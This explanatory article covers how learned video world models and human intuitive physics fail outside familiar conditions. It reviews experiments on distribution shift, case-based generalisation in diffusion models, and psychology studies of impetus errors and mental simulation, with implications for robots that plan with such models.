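# How learned intuitive physics fails outside its training data, and what this means for robots that plan with it

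## What are intuitive physics, world models and distribution shift?

Intuitive physics is the ability to predict how objects will behave without calculating from physical laws. People rely on it to catch a ball, stack plates or move a hand away from a glass that is about to tip. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) credits the first studies to the Italian psychologist Paolo Bozzi, who examined which pendulum swings and descents down a slope look natural to observers. Psychologists still disagree on whether people run a rough mental simulation or apply rules of thumb. Engineers now train neural networks to make similar predictions from video, and some robots use those predictions to choose actions.

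A robot arm is reaching across a table for a spoon when a cup rolls behind a cardboard box, out of the camera's view. The arm must act as if the cup were still there. If its predictions leave out the cup, the robot will rate a sweep behind the box as safe. If they include the cup but get its speed wrong, the arm may swing into the spot where the cup is about to come out. Psychologists use the term "object permanence" for the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight.

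The network that makes the arm's predictions is a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given an action. An agent can use it to compare plans. A video prediction model is a neural network that learns from video to fill in missing parts or predict what comes next. Many people call any good video generator a world model. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more strictly. For a robot that handles objects, the system must help predict what will happen if the robot pushes, grasps or places something.

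Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write the idea as a probability:

$$P(\text{next state, next image, reward} \mid \text{present state, action})$$

The bar means "given", so for each action the robot might take now, the model assigns probabilities to the next camera image, the next state and the reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. The state is usually a latent state, a list of numbers into which the model compresses what it sees and whose future values it may predict. Once the cup is behind the box, the current image doesn't show it, so the model has to compute the present state from the whole history of images and actions. If that state doesn't encode the cup, no later prediction step can take it into account.

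### How the predictors work

Some models produce pictures, most commonly by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a real clip in steps until only static remains, and the network learns to estimate the noise. To continue a scene, the program starts from pure noise, gives the network the opening frames as a condition, and subtracts the estimated noise step by step until a clip appears. Recent systems do this on a compressed version of the video and decode the pixels at the end (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Robotic Video World Models*). These pixel generators therefore have a latent state too, but they must be able to turn it back into an image.

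Next-token models produce the same output by replacing pieces of each compressed frame with entries from a learned codebook and predicting the codes in order, much as a language model predicts words. This produces a rollout, a sequence in which each prediction is computed from the previous one, so a small error in the cup's position at step one becomes part of the input at step two.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) predict representations of video instead of pixels. An encoder turns a partly masked video into representations, and a predictor estimates the representation of the missing part. Training reduces the distance between that estimate and the representation that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the unmasked video. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's model of that name on more than a million hours of internet video. They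 argue that a pixel generator must model unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every blade of grass, while a latent predictor can keep the path of a moving object and ignore the grass. The drawback is that people cannot watch the prediction as video.

To predict what a robot's own movement will do, a model also needs the action as an input. To build V-JEPA 2-AC (AC stands for action-conditioned), Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video of a table-top Franka arm. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position (three), orientation (three) and opening (one) between consecutive frames, at four frames a second. The training included two-step rollouts, so the predictor was trained partly on its own output.

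Robots plan with both pixel and latent models. Mei and colleagues list several planners that generate video of possible futures. They also describe using video generators to make training data and to estimate how well a control program will do before it runs on hardware. But planning usually requires many rollouts, and *QQWorld* (2026) notes that pixel prediction makes each one computationally heavy and models visual detail that may be irrelevant to control. Much recent planning work therefore uses latent models that take actions as input. Assran and colleagues ran V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms in two laboratories, where a planner searched for actions whose predicted result came close to a picture of the goal. For comparison, they adapted Cosmos, a video generator, to the same task.

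Physical mistakes are easiest to spot in models that generate pixels, because anyone can watch the video. An error in generated video is a reason to check a latent planner for the same error, but it doesn't prove that the planner makes it.

Engineers call a prediction a hallucination when it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. Wang and colleagues warn that a convincing video can still fail to preserve contact or object permanence. A latent model produces no images to look at, so "plausible" can only mean that its predicted numbers resemble those of ordinary scenes.

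Two safeguards are ensemble disagreement and safety filters. Ensemble disagreement is the spread between the predictions of several separately trained models, which engineers use as a measure of uncertainty. If five models predict five different positions for the cup, the arm should slow down. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that it predicts could lead to failure. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes filters that make this check in the world model's latent state, which lets them cover failures that are hard to write down as rules but also makes them depend on what that state contains.

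### Inside and outside the training range

Distribution shift is a change between the situations in a model's training data and the situations it meets in use. For example, in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional simulator and trained diffusion models from scratch on its videos. In the simplest scenario, a ball crosses the frame at constant speed. The training speeds ran from 1 to 4 in the simulator's units. A new video of a ball at speed 2.5 is in distribution, meaning it comes from the same range of situations as the training data, even if the model never saw that exact video, while a ball at speed 5 is out of distribution. They tested speeds from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6, along with balls smaller or larger than any in training.

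An input can be out of distribution even if it lies between values seen in training. In another experiment, the training data included only speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, so a ball moving at 2.5 fell in the gap.

Combinatorial generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of elements that were each seen in training. To test it, Kang and colleagues used scenes with a red ball and four other objects, chosen from eight types such as bars, jars and standing sticks. Of the 70 possible combinations, they used up to 60 for training and kept 10 for the test, so every object in the test was familiar and only the combination was new. A kitchen robot often faces the same problem because it has seen cups, boxes and wet tables in training, but perhaps never all of them together.

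These divisions matter because a model can get the right answer in two ways. It may have learned a rule, such as "a ball with nothing pushing it keeps its speed". Or it may imitate the most similar training example, which Kang and colleagues call case-based generalisation. Inside a densely sampled range, the two are nearly impossible to tell apart because the most similar example is almost identical to the test case. At speed 5, outside that range, the rule gives 5 while imitation gives something closer to 4.

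All of this is exact only because Kang and colleagues generated every training video themselves. They trained from scratch partly because nobody knows how much structured physical interaction is in the internet collections used to train existing models, so a supposedly new test may resemble something already in them. Assran and colleagues name the datasets behind V-JEPA 2's 22 million training samples, but that list doesn't include physical details such as the speed of each rolling cup.

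For such models, calling an event "out of distribution" is a judgement. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) collected 1,487 real clips of accidents, such as a child stumbling while running along a pavement, and had video generators continue each clip from the moment the accident became unavoidable. They use "out of distribution" to mean a departure from everyday routine, and don't claim that the training data lack such events. This is a sensible working definition, but it limits what a failure can prove. If a generator keeps the child on her feet, its training data may have contained no stumbles, or thousands of stumbles but far more children who kept running.

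### Three ways to test a predictor

The most direct test is to let the model continue a scene and measure the result. Kang and colleagues gave their models the first three frames, located each ball in the generated frames by its colour, computed its speed from frame to frame, and averaged the absolute difference from the simulator's true speed. The same procedure gives an error of about 0.01 for steady motion when applied to the real videos, so no model can be expected to achieve a lower error. The method's strength is that it examines the output itself, which a planner would use.

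Checking whether a generated clip obeys physics gets harder as scenes contain more objects. Kang and colleagues' tracking tools failed on multi-object scenes, so they had ten people judge whether each clip obeyed physics. Peddi and colleagues point out that, with real footage, a clip can look physically realistic but show the wrong outcome, or show the right outcome at a different speed from the recording. Sometimes the opening frames don't contain enough information to predict the outcome. When a ball and a gap differ in size by about a pixel, no viewer could tell from the image whether the ball fits through.

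The violation-of-expectation test came from research on infants, who cannot describe what they expect. The experimenter shows an infant a possible and an impossible event and compares the infant's surprise at each, usually by how long the infant looks. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In one pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen, but it reappears in only one of them. A model's "surprise" is the distance between the representation it predicted and the one its encoder computes from the frames that follow. The model doesn't have to generate images, so the test suits latent models, including ones built for control. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that surprise rose in such a model when an object suddenly jumped to a random place.

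An impossible video can get a higher number for reasons unrelated to physics. Untrained networks with random weights scored 58% on one set of videos about whether objects have support, where guessing gives 50%, so some pairs evidently contain other clues to which video is impossible. Garrido and colleagues therefore compared V-JEPA with untrained networks throughout. They also chose the length of preceding video that gave each model its best score on each property, so their figures are a best case.

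The surprise may also arise in the wrong part of the picture. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared the prediction error there with the usual average over all the predicted video. For a small V-JEPA model trained on head-camera footage from young children, the two scores disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs of possible and impossible videos. The overall average was higher for the impossible video in 66 pairs, but in 19 of those the error at the violation was higher for the possible video.

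That figure comes from an early stage of training, when the model was right on fewer than half the pairs. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs both before any training and at the end, so agreement alone doesn't show competence. Still, a correct total can come from the wrong place. Xu and Cai also found a pair in which several models had larger errors on the possible event, perhaps because an object was moving in that event and moving objects are harder to predict.

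In a third method, researchers freeze the network, record its internal states (the numbers at each layer) and train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some fact from them, such as an object's speed or whether a video is physically plausible. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied probes to three video diffusion models and found that they could recover plausibility at least about as easily from these models as from encoders built for representation. Probes on the compressed video that the diffusion models work on reached only chance accuracy, so the information must arise during the models' own computation. A video generator can therefore contain physical information even when the clips it produces break physical laws.

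A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later steps never use. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) stresses that results also depend on the probe. A simple linear probe tests whether information is directly accessible, while a stronger one may recover information that the network never organised in a usable form. For the arm at the table, a probe that finds the hidden cup in the latent state is encouraging, but it does not show that the cup's presence changes the predicted future. Testing that requires intervening on the state or examining the rollout.

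### Two senses of conservation

Conservation means that a quantity stays constant through a given change. Researchers use the word for two kinds of quantity. The first is number and amount, which is what developmental psychologists usually mean. Five coins are still five after someone spreads them out, and juice keeps its volume when someone pours it from a wide glass into a narrow one. Video models can visibly fail to conserve these quantities. Mei and colleagues mention generated clips in which a drink pours into a cup but the level in the cup does not change to match.

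The other group is momentum (mass times velocity) and energy. Suppose a 2 kg ball rolls at 3 metres a second into a resting 1 kg ball, head-on, in a perfectly elastic collision, which loses no energy of motion. The heavy ball continues at 1 metre a second and the light one leaves at 4. Before and after the collision, total momentum is 6 and total energy of motion is 9 joules. A clip in which both balls rolled on at 3 metres a second would keep the number of balls and might look natural to a casual viewer, but total momentum would have grown from 6 to 9. Catching this error requires measuring the speeds and knowing something about the masses, which a camera does not record. On a real table, friction also slows the balls and reduces their momentum, so a test has to allow for friction before it counts a loss of speed as an error.

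## Where does human intuitive physics go wrong, and why?

Most adults can catch a ball, but many draw the wrong path for one. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw where a moving object would go next. One problem showed a curved tube lying flat, seen from above, with a ball shooting out of its open end. The ball travels in a straight line once it is out because nothing pushes it sideways, but many students drew it still curving. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report on the experiment, gives error rates of 33% for a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube and 30% for a ball that comes loose while whirling on a string. McCloskey and colleagues report that over half of the students showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses.

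The error rate on the spiral diagram varies a good deal between studies. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, found that 62.5% of 24 students got it wrong. They put the average error rate in earlier studies at around 36%, and at 49% among people with no physics training.

The other classic error is to think that an object dropped from something moving falls straight down. A ball dropped by a walker keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point of release. In experiments that Vicovaro reviews, about half of the participants drew such a ball falling straight down. Researchers then asked people to walk along a straight path and drop a ball onto a target on the floor, and about half let go directly above the target and missed. Even when people watched videos of an object falling from a moving carrier, about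 half reported that it fell straight down. The moving carrier may distort what they see, because the object does fall straight down relative to the carrier.

### What makes the errors shrink

People make fewer errors when the problem is more familiar. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, fixed a clear spiral tube to a board and asked 80 students to draw the path a ball bearing would take on leaving the tube, and the path water would take if a hose were connected to it. Fifty-three students correctly drew a straight path for the water, but only 31 did so for the ball.

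Solving the water problem first did little to help students solve the ball problem. Among students who got the water problem right, 58% solved the ball problem when it came second and 37% when it came first, but with about 26 people in each group, this gap could be chance. A second experiment added a problem about a rifle with a curved barrel and found no sign of a benefit. Of the students who got both the water and rifle problems right, 11 of 21 solved the ball problem when it came last and 17 of 30 when it came first. One student, who had taken two years of high-school physics and earned A grades, explained that bullets and water go straight but pictured the ball following the tube around.

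Seeing the event in motion can help too. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people possible paths out of the curved tube, either as moving events or as still pictures. Adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the motion, but telling them to imagine it made no difference. However, Jennings and Davies describe an older experiment in which people who saw the ball leave its circular path on a screen did no better than people who saw only a diagram.

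Physics teaching also reduces the errors, though many researchers have doubted this. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, point out that much of the evidence for those doubts came from testing students only after a course, or from comparing people who had chosen physics with people who hadn't. They tested comparable groups before and after the lectures on motion and found significant improvements, though these varied considerably with the problem and the group.

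In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children between 4 and 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-aged children did worse than either group. A follow-up suggested that the youngest children's success didn't come from a response bias or from how they draw. The researchers concluded that schoolchildren are building theories of motion that include wrong principles.

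The straight-down error changes differently with age. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, found that preschool and kindergarten children generally expected a ball to fall straight down both when it rolled off a table and when it dropped from a moving model train. According to *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects*, most 6- and 8-year-olds still made the error when judging where to release a ball, but most 12-year-olds answered correctly. Vicovaro reports that performance on the curved tube is worst at ages 10 to 12, so children seem to be losing one error at about the age when the other is most common. This makes it hard to explain both errors by a single theory that children hold.

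### A theory, a memory or a simulation?

McCloskey proposed that people believe setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it going and gradually runs out. They would therefore expect a ball rolling through a curved tube to pick up a curved impetus and keep curving for a while after it leaves. They would also expect a carried object to fall straight down when released, because it has no impetus of its own. Medieval scholars held similar views, and many students give such reasons when asked to explain their drawings.

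The account explains both errors with one idea, and it also explains why people treat two versions of the same problem differently. They draw a forward curve for a cannonball fired off a cliff, but a vertical drop if a conveyor carries the ball to the edge at the same speed and releases it. Physics tests provide some newer support. *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* looks for wrong answers that tend to occur together, and one cluster consists of six answers that all mention a force in the direction of motion along a curved path. However, those six answers come from only two questions, and the paper describes its way of interpreting the clusters as quite subjective.

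Belief in impetus doesn't explain other errors. Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, asked 176 students how a ball's speed changes on its way from a thrower to a catcher. About 47% chose an answer in which the ball speeds up after it leaves the hand, but an impetus that only runs out cannot make a ball speed up. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, found that people's predicted paths and explanations both changed with how the problems were displayed and how people had to answer. This suggests that people make up much of the "theory" on the spot.

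McLaren, Wood and McLaren (2013) argue instead, in *Naïve Physics*, that people recall situations that look similar on the surface, extrapolate from them, and find a justification afterwards. A cyclist who drops a package sees it fall straight down alongside the bicycle, and a question about a carried object brings back that memory.

To test this, they gave 27 psychology students eight problems about falling objects, meant to share the same underlying physics. For a seagull dropping an ice cream or a plane dropping a crate, students mostly chose a vertical fall, as impetus theory predicts. For a swinging monkey that drops a banana, or a cricket bowler who drops the ball at the point of release, most chose a forward curve, although these objects were also carried. Answers also varied for objects that moved freely. Students chose a forward curve for a cannonball and a skier, but much less often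 for a waterfall or a skateboarder entering a half-pipe. One student explained the skateboarder's vertical drop by saying, "That's how skaters do it."

These results are strong evidence against a general impetus theory. They are weaker evidence that students relied on memory, since the researchers guessed which memories each scene would evoke and didn't measure them. The physics also differs between scenes. A skateboarder, for example, rides down a ramp instead of falling freely, so some students may have correctly answered a different question.

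Still, memory explains the water and the ball well. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander suggest that people first look for a relevant experience and turn to general principles, often faulty ones, only if they find none. Everyone has seen water leave a hose, so they have an experience to draw on. Kang and colleagues describe similar case-based generalisation in video models, but people seem to have a second method when no case comes to mind. Experience can also mislead. Vicovaro cites research in which waitresses made more errors than other groups about the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass, perhaps because their work trains them to attend to the glass. He suspects that many errors about motion arise in a similar way, when people apply what they feel while pushing, kicking and holding things to cases where it doesn't hold.

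The third account starts from what people do well. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that the mind runs something like the physics engine of a video game. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, set out the steps for someone judging whether a tower of blocks will fall:

1. The person forms an approximate mental picture of where each block is.
2. Because vision is imprecise, the mind starts several simulations, each with the blocks in slightly different positions.
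3. It runs each simulation forward under roughly correct physics.
4. It combines the outcomes. If the tower falls in seven runs out of ten, the person judges the chance of a fall to be about 70%.

On the simulation view, people's mental model of physics is roughly correct, and their errors come from noise. Noise can still produce a consistent bias. A barely stable tower will fall in many of the noisy simulations, so most people will call it unstable. But uncertainty about where a ball starts will not make its simulated path curve after it leaves a tube. To explain that error, a simulation theorist has to say that people weren't simulating when they drew the path.

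Some errors survive even in realistic moving scenes, where simulation ought to work best. When a ball rolls down a curved ramp with little friction, its speed at any point is proportional to the square root of the height it has lost, whatever the slope there. Vicovaro reports that most people found an animation more natural when the ball's speed depended on the slope instead. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021) tested three commitments that they consider essential to any simulation theory, one of which concerns probability. Vicovaro reports that, in the tests of the other two, people predicting how a tower would collapse were poor at noticing changes in the number and shape of its blocks, and people predicting which of two balls would land first, after a run of ramps and obstacles, tended to get the order backwards. Noise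 alone would normally bring their accuracy down towards chance, but not below it.

### The conjunction fallacy and partial simulation

Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. People who rate the combination as more likely commit the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists knew mainly from questions about people and public events. Someone who estimates chances by counting simulated runs shouldn't make this error, because every run in which a cannonball hits a sphere and the sphere lands on grass is also a run in which the sphere lands on grass.

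Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people about 0.7 seconds of a scene in which a pink sphere fell towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards it. They asked in one showing how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and in another how likely the cannonball was to hit the sphere and the sphere was then to end up on the grass. A second experiment changed the wording, in case people had read "and" as "or" or "if", and a third used new scenes.

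| Scene | People | Average rating, both events | Average rating, single event | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannonball and sphere | 60 | 44.7% | 37.4% | 0.56 |
| The same, three wordings | 180 | 46.5% | 39.4% | 0.58 |
| Two balls flying towards a bucket | 100 | 43.2% | 33.1% | 0.59 |
| One ball, a backstop and a tube | 100 | 34.7% | 31.0% | 0.34 |
| Still tower with one block of unknown weight | 100 | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.33 |

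The same 100 people judged the last three scenes. The effect size d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person, and values around 0.5 count as moderate. The wording made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, 72% of people rated the combination higher on average, so a few confused participants can't account for the result.

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people do simulate, but not always the whole scene. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so everyone simulates it. The question about the sphere alone doesn't, and some of the time people leave the cannonball out. If H means that the cannonball hits, G that the sphere lands on grass, and s is the probability that a person simulates the cannonball without a prompt, the judged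 chance of G is

$$P(G) = s\,[P(H)P(G \mid H) + P(\text{not }H)P(G \mid \text{not }H)] + (1-s)\,P(G \mid \text{not }H)$$

Suppose the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting, and the sphere has a 70% chance of landing on grass after a hit and a 10% chance after a miss. The chance of a hit followed by grass is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. A full simulation puts the total chance of grass at 58%, because it adds the 2% chance of a miss followed by grass. A person who forgets the cannonball says 10%. If people include it 87% of the time, their average estimate for grass is about 52%. They then commit the conjunction fallacy, rating grass as less likely than a hit followed by grass, even though nobody has the physics wrong.

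The figure of 87% best fitted the answers of 60 people to 15 versions of the scene. With that value, the model's predicted differences between the two ratings correlated at 0.91 with the actual differences. The model also correctly predicted that the fallacy would appear only in some scenes. Across all 15, people rated the combination about 6 points lower than the single event, as they should, but in the four scenes most like those of Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, they rated it 9 points higher.

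That is a good defence of simulation for this scene, but Bass and colleagues tested only the cannonball, and they note that people also committed the fallacy in some positions where the model predicts almost none. They suggest that partial simulation might also explain the straight-down error, if people simulate the fall and ignore the forward speed, but they haven't tested this. Vicovaro objects that nobody has explained how the mind decides which objects to leave out, and adds that people misjudge the motion of a thrown ball even when it is the most obvious object in view.

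### The same physics in a different task

Experiments that found good intuitive physics mostly asked for a single judgement, such as where a ball will land, while those that found bad intuitive physics mostly asked for a drawing or an explanation. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul separated the effect of the task from the effect of the physics by giving the same people three tasks with one pendulum.

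Participants watched a ball swing from a cord on a computer screen. In the catching task, they used a mouse to place a bucket where the ball would land after the cord was cut. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed fixed and they chose when to cut the cord. Both tasks hid the ball's fall, so participants had to predict it. Afterwards, they drew the ball's path on paper for four positions of the pendulum.

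The researchers compared the answers with a model that uses the correct equations for a ball in flight,

$$x(t) = x_0 + v_x t, \qquad y(t) = y_0 + v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where x₀ and y₀ give the ball's position at release, vₓ and v_y its horizontal and vertical speed, and g the pull of gravity. The model adds uncertainty about how far away the pendulum is, and prediction noise that grows with the length of the fall. Its predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.988 for catching and 0.998 for releasing. More tellingly, it reproduced their mistakes: the ways in which people missed the centre of the bucket correlated above 0.9 with the ways in which the model missed it. An impetus model and three other non-physical models all fitted worse.

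The correct-physics model best fit how 24 of the 32 people in the analysis caught and released the ball, but only seven people drew paths that were even roughly right. A person's catches in some trials predicted their other catches in the same situation, but didn't reliably predict their drawings. There was also no subgroup with one wrong theory for everything. A non-physical model best fit the catches and releases of the other eight people, but none of them drew paths that matched it.

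The drawing task had used still pictures, which may have given people too little information, so Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment with 67 people. Participants drew with a mouse on the screen after seeing either the swinging pendulum or only its final position. Seeing the swing gave them more information about the ball's speed but didn't help them draw the curves correctly. At the top of the swing, where the ball stops for an instant and would fall straight down if released, only 6% drew the right path after seeing the motion, compared with 24% after seeing only the still image.

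Smith and colleagues think people choose a method to suit the task. A bucket has to be in a precise place, so a simulation is worth the effort. A request to "draw the path" seems to call only for the general direction, which verbal reasoning can supply. The researchers consider it less likely that drawings are just a noisier output of the same simulation, because people describe falling objects wrongly even when they haven't drawn anything first. Either way, the results contradict an older proposal that quick intuitions contain the impetus error and careful thought corrects it, since people's physics was more accurate in the intuitive task.

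Moving a hand through space differs from moving a mouse, and the evidence on bodily action is mixed. In a study by Jennings and Davies, students who reached for a real ball as it left a spiral tube were far more accurate than those who drew its path or picked it from a set of options. The comparison is loose, though, because a reach counted as correct if the hand came within an inch of the true path, while a drawing had to be straight. In another study that Vicovaro reviews, children pushed a ball off a raised surface to hit a target on the ground. The right speed is proportional to D/√H, where D is the distance to the target and H is the height of the surface. The children took account of the height when they pushed the ball, but ignored it when they made judgements about the speed.

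The walkers who let go of the ball directly above the target are evidence on the other side. *Development of naive beliefs about moving objects* reports that children who hold the straight-down belief also release the ball later than children who don't. Jennings and Davies cite an experiment in which people had to push a puck through a C-shaped path. Only a straight push would work, but 25% of them showed some sign of trying to send the puck around the bend.

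A wrong drawing or explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person will act wrongly. Successful action is also weak evidence of correct prediction, because some actions require little prediction. Jennings and Davies describe how a baseball outfielder can reach a fly ball by running so that it seems to move in a straight line at constant speed, adjusting as they go without working out where it will land. In virtual reality, outfielders have caught balls whose paths broke the laws of physics. A person who drops a ball while walking can't adjust after letting go, so their prediction must already be right.

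## What do video models do with motion outside their training range?

Familiarity matters for video models as well as for people, and Kang and colleagues measured how much. Their simulator made 32-frame clips of three kinds of motion. In uniform motion, a single ball moves at constant speed. In a collision, two balls of different sizes roll towards each other and rebound without losing energy. In parabolic motion, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity. All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass.

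For each kind of motion, the researchers trained separate diffusion models on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips. The models had about 22, 90 or 310 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns during training. Written as a formula, the velocity error for a clip is

$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\left|v_t^i - \hat{v}_t^i\right|$$

N is the number of balls, and T is the set of frames used to compute the error. T excludes any frame where part of a ball is out of view and, for collisions, all frames before the impact. The velocity of ball i at time t is v in the generated clip and v̂ in the simulator. If a ball should move at 5 but moves at 4.6 in every generated frame, the error is 0.4.

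For uniform motion inside the training range, the smallest model, trained on the fewest clips, had an error of 0.022, and the 310-million-parameter model, trained on the most clips, had an error of 0.012. The measuring procedure accounts for 0.010. Outside the range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. An error of that size would be less than 9% of the speed of a ball that should move at 5, but 85% of the speed of one that should move at 0.5.

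Using more data and larger models reduced the error inside the training range almost to the lowest possible level, but did not reliably reduce the error outside it. The middle-sized model's out-of-range error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A fourth model, with 456 million parameters, did no better. Errors for collisions and parabolic motion were also roughly ten times higher outside the range than inside it. For collisions, the researchers also gave a model the starting state as numbers or as a written description. Neither helped inside the range. Outside it, the numbers made the error slightly worse and the description made it much worse, perhaps because the model fitted the extra input too closely to its training examples.

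### Gaps and edges

These models handle an unfamiliar speed much better if the training data include similar speeds both above and below it. In the experiment that left out all speeds between 1.25 and 3.75, a ball that started at one of the missing speeds sped up or slowed down towards one of the trained bands once the model began predicting its motion. With a narrower gap, the model kept most balls at the right speed. Putting some of the middle speeds back also helped, even though the total number of clips stayed the same.

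Kang and colleagues repeated this with collisions. Each collision is a point on a graph with one ball's starting speed on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The researchers removed square patches of points from the training data. Inside patches surrounded by training points, the predicted speeds after impact were about as accurate as in range. Beyond the outer edge of the training points, the errors were large. A model can fill a patch by blending nearby examples, but predicting past the edge requires the collision rule or something close to it.

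### New combinations of familiar objects

The same researchers got a much better result when the novelty lay in the combination of objects. In the scenes with a red ball and four other objects, everything began at rest, then fell and collided. The judges, who went by their first impressions, called these shares of the generated clips implausible:

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Training clips | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
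|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

More training data helped here because each extra combination of objects gave the model more examples of how several objects interact at once. Even the smallest training set included every pairing of the eight object types, and the test used sizes and positions within the training ranges. By contrast, training on three million clips of balls at speeds from 1 to 4 gives a model no examples at speed 5.

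The number of clips rose along with the number of combinations, so the table doesn't show whether variety or quantity made the difference. Kang and colleagues credit variety. The 10% can't be compared directly with the 36-fold error above, because someone judging by first impression may well miss a ball that moves a little too slowly.

A video model trained on clips of balls colliding and separate clips of a ball bouncing off a wall could combine the two events correctly. But when the bounce clips contained no red ball, the red ball in the test sometimes vanished after the collision. The researchers suggest that the model was following its most similar training clips, which had no red ball in them.

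### Evidence for case-based generalisation

To test this idea, Kang and colleagues trained a model on balls moving from left to right at speeds from 2.5 to 4, then gave it slower balls. The balls it generated moved too fast, as they would if the model were imitating its training clips. They trained a second model with mirrored clips added, a common form of data augmentation, so its training data also showed fast balls moving left. This model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its velocity wouldn't do this, even if its training had biased it toward high speeds.

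The researchers think the model took the mirrored clips as the closest match, but those clips aren't the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at 1 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward ball in training and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one. So if the model matches cases, it must measure similarity by something other than velocity alone. The main experiments also used mirroring as standard, so reversals like this may account for part of their out-of-range error.

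Another set of experiments tested which attributes matter most for similarity by putting two in conflict. For example, the researchers trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball. The blue ball turned into a blue square as soon as the opening frames ended, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. When colour conflicted with size, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. Across the pairs tested, colour took priority, followed by size, velocity and then shape.

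A model that had learned that objects keep their shape would have kept the red square in the opening frames square, even though none of those training clips showed a red square. In a control experiment with only red balls, where colour gave no conflicting cue, size and velocity stayed accurate.

Kang and colleagues suspect that the order depends on how much of the image each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes nearly all of its pixels, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, because turning a ring into a ball also changes the pixels in its centre. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring, so colour was no longer always preserved over shape. The order therefore seems to reflect a training objective that penalises differences in the image, and it may change with the objects. People also seem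 to answer some motion problems from remembered cases, but they match cases by the kind of situation, such as water leaving a hose.

### How far the result reaches

These models were small, and almost all were trained from scratch on a single kind of clip from a plain, two-dimensional simulation. Kang and colleagues also tested one pretrained generator, Stable Video Diffusion, by training it further on uniform motion. Its error was 0.0505 in range and 0.9081 out of range, compared with 0.0138 and 0.3583 for a 90-million-parameter model trained from scratch. Pretraining on internet video didn't help in this test, but the test covered only one early generator and one task. Stable Video Diffusion did worse than the small model even on familiar speeds, so it may have adapted badly to the simulator's simple pictures.

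The clips contain enough information to extrapolate, so the problem lies in how an ordinary video model learns from them. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) used the same simulator to train a model whose latent state has motion built into it, so that positions follow from velocities step by step. Outside the training range, this model did far better than a standard diffusion model, despite being much smaller.

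### Do large generators follow the physics they are given?

Researchers can test a large generator without knowing its training data by changing one physical quantity in the request and measuring whether the motion changes with it. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) did this with three open generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter. They gave each one a picture and a prompt that set the scene on, for example, the Moon or Jupiter. They then tracked the object in the generated clip, fitted the equation of motion to its path and calculated the gravity, friction or bounciness that the path implied. On clips from a simulator, this procedure recovered the true values almost perfectly.

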